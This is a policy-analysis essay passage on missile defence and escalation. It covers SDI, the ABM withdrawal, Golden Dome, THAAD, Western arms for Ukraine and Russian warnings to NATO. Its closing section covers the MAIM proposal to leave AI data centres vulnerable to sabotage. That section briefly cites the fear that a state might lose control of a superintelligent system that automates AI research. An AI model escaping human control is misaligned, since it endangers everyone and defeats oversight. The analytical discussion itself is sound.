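The treaty's preamble said that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms, but both countries had far more strategic warheads in the mid-1980s than in 1972, mainly because they put several warheads on individual missiles. The race might have been worse without the treaty, but nobody can show by how much. The Joint Chiefs could also claim some credit for the negotiations, since the talks began in late 1969, a few months after the US Senate narrowly approved a missile-defence deployment.

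### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers and interceptors in space, which the treaty barred both sides from deploying. The United States never deployed SDI, and later plans were smaller. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an early version of SDI included about 1,000 ground-based interceptors and one or several thousand in space. President Clinton's advisers planned to start with 20 ground-based interceptors.

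SDI did complicate disarmament for a time, but the Soviet Union dropped its objection when it wanted a treaty enough. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. Four months later Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on SDI, and the two leaders signed one in December 1987.

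The physicist and arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). He found that Soviet officials took SDI seriously but soon decided not to match it, because they could defeat it more cheaply with countermeasures. One was a warhead that would glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere instead of following a predictable arc. Engineers were still working on it when the Soviet Union collapsed.

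### Did leaving the treaty cause the Russian and Chinese build-up?

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, so that it could defend itself against states such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002. The American system that followed now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Even a moderate attack would overwhelm it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

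In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. They included

- Sarmat, a heavy missile with enough range to reach the United States from the south
- Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to destroy coastal cities
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach from any direction.

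The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego accept this explanation, writing in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026) that the withdrawal gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up development of weapons that could evade or penetrate defences. Putin's word is weak evidence by itself, since he had strong reason to blame Washington for an expensive arms programme and gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election.

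The designs are better evidence. Poseidon and Burevestnik make little military sense unless Russia was worried about interceptors, because ordinary missiles can destroy a city faster and more cheaply. Sarmat and Avangard are weaker evidence. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile that was built in Ukraine, so Russia would have needed a successor anyway. Avangard grew out of a glide vehicle that Soviet engineers began in the 1980s, so it was a response to missile defence, but initially to SDI, while the ABM Treaty was still in force.

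After the withdrawal, Russia's deployed strategic warheads fell from roughly 5,000 in 2002 to about 1,550 in 2011, as it retired old missiles and signed new treaties with the United States. But Russia also abandoned START II the day after the ABM Treaty lapsed, which left it free to keep land-based missiles with several warheads, a type the agreement would have banned. On this evidence, the withdrawal affected the kinds of weapons Russia built much more than their number. The treaty limits on warheads may be part of the reason, since they kept Russia from responding to a missile shield in the simplest way, by adding warheads.

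China had more cause for concern than Russia. Suppose again that a first strike destroys 90% of a country's missiles and each interceptor works half the time. Russia would have about 155 of its 1,550 warheads left, and 44 interceptors would stop 22 of them. In 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, each with a single warhead. Two would survive, and 44 interceptors would almost certainly stop both.

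But China did not start expanding its arsenal quickly until almost two decades after the American withdrawal. The Pentagon estimated that it had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and just over 600 in 2024. Scholars disagree about the reasons for the build-up. Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), stress Chinese fears about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and about American willingness to use nuclear weapons in a limited war. Tong Zhao, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), puts more weight on a belief among Chinese leaders that a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise. If Zhao is right, an American promise to limit interceptors would not have prevented much of the build-up. The delay does not rule out missile defence as one of several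 causes, though, because China had more money and better technology in 2020 than in 2002.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack on the United States, including attacks by Russia and China. On 17 September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon intends to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" and a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not ready yet.

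Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, estimated about $1.2 trillion over twenty years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The two figures are for different systems, because the Pentagon had not released its design and CBO instead costed one that would do roughly what Trump's order asked for. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on how many interceptors go into space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Even the smaller programme is short of money. Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the programme was unlikely to get it.

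Space interceptors are expensive because they have to hit a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are burning. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the Congressional Budget Office's calculation that engaging ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors. Each would last about five years, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over two decades, for a total of $743 billion.

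That is about $74 billion for each missile in a salvo. A rival could add an eleventh missile for a tiny fraction of that, so the attacker has an enormous advantage on Jervis's test of what it takes to offset a rival's spending. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. The cost comparison is less unfavourable to a defence against North Korea, which has far fewer missiles and much less money to build more.

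#### Could it be dangerous even if it doesn't work?

Lamb and Grego argue that the programme will make the United States less safe even if it never works. They write that rivals respond to what a shield might become, so a plan to stop every missile, with a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars, gives those rivals a reason to add weapons now. Lamb and Grego also think Russia or China might shoot down space interceptors before the constellation was complete, partly because the interceptors could also destroy satellites.

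Speed is another problem. Their War on the Rocks article estimates that a boost-phase system could not confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after a launch, which would leave its interceptors 45 to 75 seconds to reach most current long-range missiles. No president could deliberate in that time, so the decision to fire would depend on software and on rules written in advance, and a mistake in a crisis could be hard to correct.

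Another worry is that Russia can now add warheads without breaking a treaty. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep the main limits for another year, and Trump called this a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline. Putin also said, when he made the offer, that Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space. Wolf (2026) reported in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that, a few days after the expiry, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

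Golden Dome does not seem to have been the main reason New START ended. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. A senior American official, quoted by RFE/RL, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when the United States faced several. The expiry matters because Russia could now respond to Golden Dome by putting more warheads on existing missiles, which is faster than developing another weapon like Poseidon.

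Supporters of Golden Dome answer that the threats are growing whether or not the United States defends itself. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, pointed to heavy Chinese investment in hypersonic and space weapons when an interviewer asked whether the programme might be destabilising. He said the government was responsible for protecting its citizens. Lamb and Grego's own examples give the supporters' argument some support. If Russia and China are already building weapons to defeat a shield much larger than the present one, cancelling Golden Dome might not persuade them to stop.

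The missile-defence analyst Tom Karako describes a danger that McNamara did not face. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that only nuclear weapons could once reach the United States from another continent, and using them would invite a counter-attack. He said a rival may soon be able to cripple important targets with conventional missiles and hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear ones. The threat of nuclear retaliation is least convincing against such an attack, so a defence that could defeat it could be of considerable value.

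Some parts of the programme would not weaken a rival's deterrent. In 1966 McNamara himself saw a role for a limited system that could protect American missiles, intercept a missile launched by accident, or defeat a small Chinese attack or a small-scale Soviet attempt at blackmail. Guetlein's first stage has similar aims. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike makes American retaliation more certain, much as the treaty did by allowing each side one site around its capital.

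But rivals cannot tell whether the programme will stop there. Trump's order still calls for a defence against Russia and China, and companies are due to test interceptors in space from 2027. Guetlein says the Pentagon keeps the design from the public so as not to "give the adversary a heads up", according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. The secrecy may make the system harder to defeat, but it also means Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the version in the president's order.

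SDI comes closest to testing the claim that a missile shield can be dangerous even if it does not work. It delayed an arms agreement and prompted new countermeasures, but it did not lead to an attack, and Podvig's evidence suggests that it had a limited effect on the size of the Soviet arsenal. Lamb and Grego therefore have good evidence for predicting new countermeasures, but less for saying that Golden Dome will "almost certainly" increase the nuclear threat. CBO was more cautious, calling the strategic consequences "unclear" and noting that Russia and China could already overwhelm the system it costed but might enlarge their arsenals anyway.

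The version of Golden Dome that is easiest to justify would be a limited, publicly disclosed, ground-based system with no interceptors in space. It would not aim to stop a Russian attack, which even the more expensive version could not do.

### THAAD and Chinese economic pressure

A rival can also punish a country for hosting missile defences, without building anything itself. In July 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test, Seoul and Washington agreed to station an American battery called THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) in southern South Korea. Its interceptors destroy shorter-range missiles as they come down, and cannot stop Chinese missiles on their way to the United States. China objected mainly to the radar, which its officials feared could track missiles launched from China early in flight and help American defences elsewhere tell warheads from decoys. The United States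 said it would point the radar at North Korea, but China could not be sure it would stay pointed there.

China stopped group tours to South Korea in March 2017 and kept South Korean pop music and television off the air, but never formally announced sanctions. Citing fire-safety violations, inspectors closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, which had provided a golf course for the battery. Lotte sold its supermarkets in China the following year.

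The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. The Hyundai Research Institute, a private South Korean think tank, estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost the country 8.5 trillion won that year, or about $7.5 billion. That was roughly 0.5% of its economy, and about eight times what the institute expected China to lose. Lotte and the tourist trade suffered severe damage, but South Korean exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, helped by computer chips that Chinese factories needed.

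In October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to repair relations. South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, had just told parliament that her government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile-defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. South Korea kept the battery it had. A later South Korean government said in 2022 that these "three noes" were not binding promises.

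Nothing suggests that the battery made China more willing to fight South Korea, so the case fits the veto argument better than the fear of provocation. China lost little by applying pressure, which failed to remove the battery but got South Korea to disavow further measures. The bargain may still have been reasonable for South Korea, because it kept the battery it had wanted against North Korea and gave up only defences it had no immediate plans to buy.

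## Arms for Ukraine and the air defence of NATO since 2022

When President Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Western governments have since given Ukraine rocket artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles that can hit targets inside Russia. They usually hesitated first, partly because of Russian warnings, but they went ahead so often that the war provides an unusually long series of warnings to compare with what Russia did next.

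Some warnings were never tested. Early in the war Ukraine asked NATO to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. Putin said he would treat any country that tried it as a participant in the war. NATO refused Ukraine's request, so nobody knows whether he meant it.

Another Russian warning came partly true. On 12 March 2022 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called convoys of Western arms legitimate targets. The next day Russian missiles killed dozens of people at a training base in western Ukraine, less than 25 km from Poland. But Russia has never openly attacked the Polish airfields and railways through which much of the aid passes.

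### Warnings, delays and deliveries

In March 2022 Poland offered to hand its Soviet-designed MiG-29 fighters to the United States, which could pass them to Ukraine. The Pentagon rejected the plan. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said American intelligence thought Russia might mistake the transfer for an escalation and react in a way that made a clash with NATO more likely. He also said the aircraft would do little for Ukraine's air force. A year later Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s themselves, and Russia did not attack either country.

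Most of the other decisions followed a similar course. They appear here in the order in which the weapons arrived or Ukraine first used them.

| Weapon | Russian warning | Delay | Arrival or first use | Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS launchers, with rockets reaching about 80 km | June 2022: Putin says Russia will hit new targets if longer-range missiles follow | Some weeks of American hesitation | June 2022 | Moves ammunition depots back; announces wider territorial aims |
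| MiG-29 fighters | March 2022: countries that let Ukrainian aircraft fly from their airfields may become parties to the war | A year | March 2023 | Threatens to destroy the aircraft |
| Leopard 2 and other Western tanks | February 2023: Putin says Russia's answer will not end with armoured vehicles | Germany holds out until the United States also promises tanks | March 2023 | Attacks the tanks in Ukraine |
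| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | June 2023: Russia will strike "decision-making centres" in Ukraine if Ukraine fires it at Crimea | About three months after Britain offers longer-range weapons | May 2023 | Continues its missile attacks on Ukraine |
| ATACMS, an American ballistic missile | September 2022: supplying it would make the United States a party to the war | 13 months | October 2023 | Putin calls the delivery a mistake |
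| F-16 fighters | July 2023: Russia will treat them as a nuclear threat | President Biden refuses in January 2023 and relents in May; training takes another year | Summer 2024 | Attacks Ukrainian airfields |
| Permission to fire ATACMS and Storm Shadow deep into Russia | September 2024: Putin says it would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia | Several months | November 2024 | Revises its nuclear doctrine; fires a new missile at Ukraine |

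The Russian defence minister's warning about Crimea was unusually specific, but it soon failed. Two days after he gave it, missiles damaged a bridge linking Crimea to the mainland, and Russian-installed officials said the missiles were probably Storm Shadows. Russia went on bombing Ukraine much as before.

Russia's most dramatic response came in November 2024. On the 19th, Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into the Russian region of Bryansk, and Putin signed a revised doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Two days later Russia fired Oreshnik, a new missile able to carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin presented the strike as an answer to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles. But Russia had warned Washington about half an hour before the launch, which suggests that it wanted to frighten Western governments without making them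 think a nuclear attack had begun.

Some Russian responses are hard to connect to a particular arms delivery. In March 2023, days after Britain said it would send armour-piercing shells containing depleted uranium, Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He mentioned the shells, but also said that the Belarusian leader had long been asking for the nuclear weapons.

### Two readings of the record

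Critics of the delays think that the warnings were mostly bluff and that Ukrainians died because the West believed them. President Zelensky made this argument in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region. He said the operation had shown that the idea of Russian red lines was an illusion.

The best evidence that delay harmed Ukraine concerns particular weapons. When ATACMS missiles arrived in October 2023, Ukraine used them to destroy about a dozen helicopters at two airfields, by British estimates. Russian attack helicopters had helped to stop Ukraine's armoured columns that June, before the missiles arrived. Delay also gave Russia time to adapt. In September 2024 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Russia had already moved the aircraft that dropped glide bombs on Ukraine beyond the range of ATACMS.

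Estimating how many lives earlier deliveries would have saved is much harder. Minefields did at least as much as helicopters to stop the 2023 offensive. Governments also held weapons back because their own stocks were low, crews needed training, or legislators would not approve the money. For example, Ukrainian deaths from the shell shortage in early 2024, while the US Congress was blocking an aid bill, were not due to Washington's fear of Putin.

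Defenders of gradual delivery accept that Russia did not attack NATO, but they think Western caution is part of the reason. The political scientist Austin Carson argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that going slowly had helped to keep the war from spreading. If Ukraine receives a rocket with a range of 80 km and later a missile that flies 165 km, Russia has time to learn that it can tolerate each one, and it never has to decide quickly how to respond to tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles all at once.

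The seven decisions in the table are not enough by themselves to show how risky such steps are. If each had carried an independent 10% risk of a Russian attack on a NATO country, there would still have been a 48% chance of no attack after all seven. With a 30% risk each time, that chance would have been about 8%. The record is therefore good evidence that Russia was not on the verge of attacking NATO over every delivery, but it cannot rule out a 10% risk each time. Many governments would think that too high for a step that could lead to nuclear war.

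As with the lists of wars, there may also be selection bias, because Western leaders probably approved the deliveries that looked safest.

### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

American officials worried most about nuclear use when Russia was losing ground. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in a few days. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said Russia would use every weapon it had to protect its territory, adding that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including land that Russia did not control.

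On 6 October Biden told donors that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Later that month Russia's defence minister told several Western counterparts that Ukraine was planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim and said Russia might be preparing a pretext for escalation. In early November the *New York Times* reported that senior Russian commanders had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, one designed for the battlefield. Putin had not taken part, and the White House said it had seen no sign that Russia was preparing to use one.

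In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward describes an intelligence assessment that put the chance of nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine surrounded the roughly 30,000 Russian troops around Kherson. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk" of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, but that the West should not let Russian sabre-rattling intimidate it unnecessarily.

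Ukraine never surrounded those troops, because Russia withdrew them across the Dnipro river by 11 November. Putin had just declared Kherson part of Russia, yet he did not keep his promise to defend Russian territory by all available means when he lost the city. But the American assessment concerned the encirclement of an army, which did not happen, so the peaceful outcome does not show that the assessment was wrong.

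The scare only weakly supports withholding weapons. The United States kept supplying HIMARS rockets throughout, and announced in late September that it would order 18 more launchers for Ukraine, although it still refused to send ATACMS. American officials seem to have feared a sudden Russian collapse more than the arrival of any particular weapon. That fear might lead a government to limit how fast Ukraine could advance, but it would be no reason to withhold air defences, which cannot be used to surround troops.

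Washington also tried deterrence and diplomacy. It told Russia privately that nuclear use would have catastrophic consequences, and in November China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats. Putin's restraint may have owed something to either effort, or to his own view that a nuclear weapon would not have helped him much.

### Finland and Sweden join NATO

Russia also warned Finland and Sweden against seeking protection in NATO. The day after the invasion, its foreign ministry said there would be serious military and political consequences if either joined. In April 2022 the former president Dmitry Medvedev said Russia might respond by putting nuclear weapons in the Baltic region. Lithuania's defence minister replied that Russia already kept some in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast. In May, as the two countries prepared to apply, the foreign ministry promised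 "military-technical" steps, a term vague enough to include an attack. Putin was milder, saying that their membership was no direct threat but that Russia would respond to NATO forces or bases on their soil.

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO together on 18 May 2022. Finland joined on 4 April 2023 and Sweden, delayed by Turkey and Hungary, on 7 March 2024. The period between applying and joining should have been the most dangerous, because Russia could still act before the alliance's promise of mutual defence took effect. Britain promised to help both countries if Russia attacked in the meantime. Russia did not attack, but it was in a poor position to do so because it had sent many of the troops based near Finland to fight in Ukraine.

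Russia did respond in smaller ways. It stopped selling electricity to Finland in May 2022, officially because of unpaid bills. In late 2023 about 1,300 people without visas reached Finnish border posts from Russia. Finland took this to be deliberate pressure and closed the border. Russia created a new military district facing the Nordic countries in 2024, and satellite photographs from 2025 showed it expanding bases near Finland. Finnish officials expect many more Russian troops there once the war in Ukraine ends.

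By late 2026 Finland and Sweden were more closely involved in NATO's defences, and Russia had attacked neither. Swedish fighters were helping to protect Polish airspace that November. Russia's warnings were therefore a poor guide to the first years of membership. They may prove more accurate about what Russia builds along the border, although nobody can be sure how much it would have built anyway.

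### The missiles that fell in Poland

On 20 November 2026, during a large attack on Ukraine, three Russian cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland, injuring nobody. Polish officials first spoke of two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors found that all three were Kh-101s, according to Sega's *В Полша са се взривили три руски ракети* (2026).

The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a deliberate provocation, while President Trump said it was unintended. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, agreed with Tusk. Antena 3's *ISW* reports that one missile fell about 35 km from an exercise in which several thousand troops were rehearsing a post-war deployment to Ukraine, on a day when allied defence ministers were due to visit. The timing suggests intent but does not prove it. UA.News' *An "Air Shield" for Warsaw* (2026) lists another Kh-101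 that crashed in Poland on 30 July during a bombardment of western Ukraine. First reports can also be wrong. After a missile killed two Poles in November 2022, early accounts such as Kosc's *Russian missiles reportedly stray over Polish border, killing two* (2022) blamed Russia, but investigators later traced the deaths to Ukrainian air defence.

The available evidence suggests that NATO failed to shoot the missiles down for reasons other than fear of escalation. According to Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland*, a Swedish pilot had permission to fire once he had identified his target, but could not identify it in bad weather. The Polish commander said the situation did not meet the rules for opening fire, according to Antena 3. The two accounts are compatible if those rules required the pilot to identify the target.

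Falling debris may have been another concern. After a similar incursion in March 2024, a Polish military spokesman said that such a missile weighs more than two tonnes, including 400 kg of explosive, and that its wreckage would land on Poland. He also said, in Interfax-Ukraine's *У Польщі пояснили, чому не стали збивати російську крилату ракету*, that the missile had been about to leave Polish airspace.

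In September 2025 Polish and Dutch fighter jets destroyed some of the roughly twenty Russian drones that had entered Poland. Russia did not respond by attacking either country, which counts against the idea that any use of force by NATO would start a wider war. But the shooting did not stop the incursions, and two weeks later NATO told Russia that they "must stop" (Kyiv Independent, *'They must stop' — NATO promises robust response to Russian airspace violations*). NATO's warnings did not work very well either. By August 2026 the alliance was describing new violations in Poland and Romania as evidence of Russia's "increasing tolerance for risk" (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *NATO condemns Russian airspace violations in Poland, Romania*).

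### The proposal to intercept missiles over Ukraine

According to the statement in Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026), NATO sent an airborne radar aircraft further forward after the November incident, and its commander began considering other deployments. Poland also had a new procedure that lets pilots engage a target without seeing it, using radar data, speed, altitude and allied intelligence. These steps add protection without bringing NATO forces into combat over Ukraine.

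Poland's other proposal goes further. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that if missiles were heading for Poland, shooting them down over Ukraine at Ukraine's request could be self-defence. He later said the idea had come from Kyiv.

It is difficult to know where a missile is going. In December 2023 a Russian missile flew 40 km into Poland and returned to Ukraine after three minutes. If Poland waits until it is sure that a missile will cross the border, it may lose the chance to fire. If it fires early, it will probably destroy some missiles aimed at Ukrainian cities. That would save lives, but it would also make Poland a direct participant in Ukraine's air defence, which NATO has avoided since it rejected the no-fly zone.

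NATO's foreign ministers discussed the proposal in Brussels on 2 December 2026 but did not agree on it. Lithuania, Canada and Romania supported it, while Belgium and Sweden worried that it would worsen relations with Russia, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *The Kremlin has threatened Poland with a symmetrical response*. Estonia's minister, who also supported it, warned that without firm red lines Russia would continue to "push and push", according to Entrevue's *NATO*. Germany's minister said the alliance would defend its own territory, no more and no less.

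Italy's position is less clear. Sky TG24's *Polonia, proposta di abbattere droni russi in Ucraina divide alleati* (2026) lists it among the opponents of the proposal to shoot down Russian drones in Ukraine, but HotNews.ro's *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO în privința solicitării majore* says Italy's minister thought the proposal legitimate, though unlikely to succeed. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saw no reason for controversy, since a country has the right to shoot down a missile fired at it. He also warned that the war could spread.

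Sikorski did not give up. He asked behind closed doors for NATO's military leadership to assess a modified version, according to *NATO, divizată în privința răspunsului față de Rusia* (Moise, 2026). Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, would not say whether Poland needed the alliance's approval to act alone.

On 3 December the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Polish interceptions over Ukraine would be "very confrontational" and would force Russia to take "symmetrical actions". He did not say what those would be, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kremlin threatens 'symmetrical actions' if Poland shoots down Russian missiles over Ukraine*. At the same time he complained about Ukrainian drones that Russia claims are flying through NATO countries' airspace, so Russia might shoot those down. That would be far more dangerous than another missile attack on Ukraine. But the veto argument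 applies here too, because Russia gave up nothing by making the threat and made it while the allies were still arguing.

### Rutte's defence of restraint

At the December meeting, journalists repeatedly asked Rutte whether NATO's caution was encouraging Russia. One compared the alliance to a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it is too late to jump. Rutte rejected this, saying NATO would respond when and how it chose, sometimes out of public view, and would not simply copy Russia's actions. His examples in Report's *Рютте* (2026) include patrols to protect cables under the Baltic Sea and measures against the "shadow fleet", the tankers that help Russia evade sanctions. In Habertürk's *NATO Genel Sekreteri Rutte 3. Dünya Savaşı ihtimalini değerlendirdi*, he adds that Russia knows what NATO can do and is already paying a high price.

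The day before, he had said that NATO was "not a threat" to Russia but was "more powerful than you" (Vanguard's *'We are more powerful than you,' NATO chief tells Russia* (2026)).

There is a reasonable case for a different kind of response. NATO gains nothing by firing a stray missile into Russia, and better radar over Poland may protect more people than a dramatic gesture. Hidden measures can also make it easier for Russia to back down without losing face. But the public cannot judge measures it doesn't know about, and the visible evidence is not encouraging, since Russian missiles were still landing in Poland more than a year after NATO told Russia to stop. Rutte may be right that Russia would have done worse without NATO's response, but he has not given outsiders any way to check.

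### The Pentagon's request for softer language

On 30 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the Pentagon had urged several NATO countries, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, to tone down their statements about Russia. The Pentagon would not comment on private conversations. According to Arab News' version of the report, *Pentagon tells Europeans to cool their rhetoric on Russia, sources say*, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told one Baltic official that there should be no "poking" of the Russians. He objected to Europeans describing Russia as "cornered like a rat". Estonia's prime minister had used a similar phrase about Putin in September.

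If the report is accurate, the request involves less sacrifice than many other forms of restraint, because a country can stop calling Putin a rat and keep all its air defences. Dafoe and colleagues' work also suggests that public disrespect can make an adversary more willing to fight. But some European officials say voters need to hear plain descriptions of the threat in order to accept higher military spending, so giving those up could eventually weaken defences. The United States was also trying to negotiate an end to the war and had offered Russia relief from sanctions, so it may have been as concerned about the talks as about the risk of attack.

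Tusk has described a similar disagreement over the missiles. He said the United States did not want a strong reaction to start a new spiral of escalation. He said he understood this but did not always agree with American assessments of such incidents.

### What would distinguish bluff from successful caution

Russian records would be the best evidence. If they show that officials drafted the warnings to slow Western deliveries and never prepared to carry them out, the critics of delay are largely right. Gradual delivery probably helped if the records show instead that commanders prepared strikes on supply bases in Poland and that Putin held back because each new weapon seemed tolerable.

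Sudden escalations offer a partial test of whether Russia tolerated Western weapons because they arrived slowly. If it did, abrupt shocks should have provoked it more. Ukraine invaded Kursk in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones, hidden in lorries, damaged strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russia did not use nuclear weapons or openly attack NATO after either operation. This partly supports the critics, but Ukraine carried out both operations itself, and Russia may have been more willing to tolerate a shock from Ukraine than one from NATO.

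Western arms for Ukraine may have provoked Russia to retaliate with sabotage, which it could deny. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted nearly three times as many suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2024 as in 2023. To show that these were retaliation, investigators would need orders that mention the arms deliveries, or evidence that attacks rise after major deliveries and fall when aid slows. A steady increase could just as easily reflect Russia's growing network of hired saboteurs.

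Western records matter too, because the case for small steps does not by itself justify long gaps between them. The United States sent ATACMS sixteen months after HIMARS, and could have sent them after only a few. If American records show that each reversal followed new intelligence about how Russia would react, the waiting served a purpose. If officials changed their minds because allies pressed them or Ukraine was losing ground, while their view of Russia stayed the same, they could probably have sent the weapons sooner at no greater risk.

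## Whether to harden AI data centres and laboratories

Companies train their most capable AI models in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. A finished model is essentially a set of files, called its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough chips. A government worried about foreign attack could harden the facilities, networks and models, which means making them difficult to destroy, sabotage or steal. It could guard the buildings, bury them, spread the chips over many sites, or protect the weights from spies.

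Hardening AI data centres and laboratories does not directly hurt anyone. Yet some writers on AI security think the United States and China should agree to leave their largest AI projects vulnerable. They fear that a rival about to lose its ability to stop such a project might attack while it still could.

### The proposal to stay vulnerable

The idea comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of an AI data company. They call their deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, states discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The argument runs as follows:

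1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even by cancelling their nuclear deterrents.
2. A state racing to build it might instead lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals would therefore see their survival at risk whether the project succeeded or failed, and would try to disable it.
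4. They could do so fairly easily, by methods ranging from spying and covert interference to open attack.
5. A government that understands this will expect to lose any project aimed at dominance, so it has little reason to start one.

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a developer could hand AI research over entirely to AI, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". It gives the example of 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of work would fit into a year. A rival that started six months later would be about five years behind, measured at the old rate of progress.

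Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a data centre from sabotage by building it underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still do damage, and a rival could interfere during construction or threaten something else the state valued. The delay may matter more than the money because it gives a rival several years to catch up or attack.

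"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends formal understandings against fortifying AI data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. Even if hardening is impractical, the paper argues, rumours of it alone could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun. The paper also calls for large data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for inspections that could show which sites only serve customers.

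Lamb and Grego's similar argument about Golden Dome is at least supported by a record of Soviet and Russian countermeasures. There is no comparable record for fortified data centres, so the danger that they would provoke an adversary is still a prediction.

### The reply of September 2025

Critics at RAND, a research organisation, objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well carry on and hope that any sabotage fails.

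Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the threat would be useful even against a state that continued its project. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose a less dangerous method if rivals reserved their most severe threats for an intelligence recursion. If it hardened its project while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

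This reply exposes a difficulty in the proposal. A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to harden its data centres and laboratories, but under the proposal, states should forgo hardening, and a state that hardens anyway provides evidence against itself.

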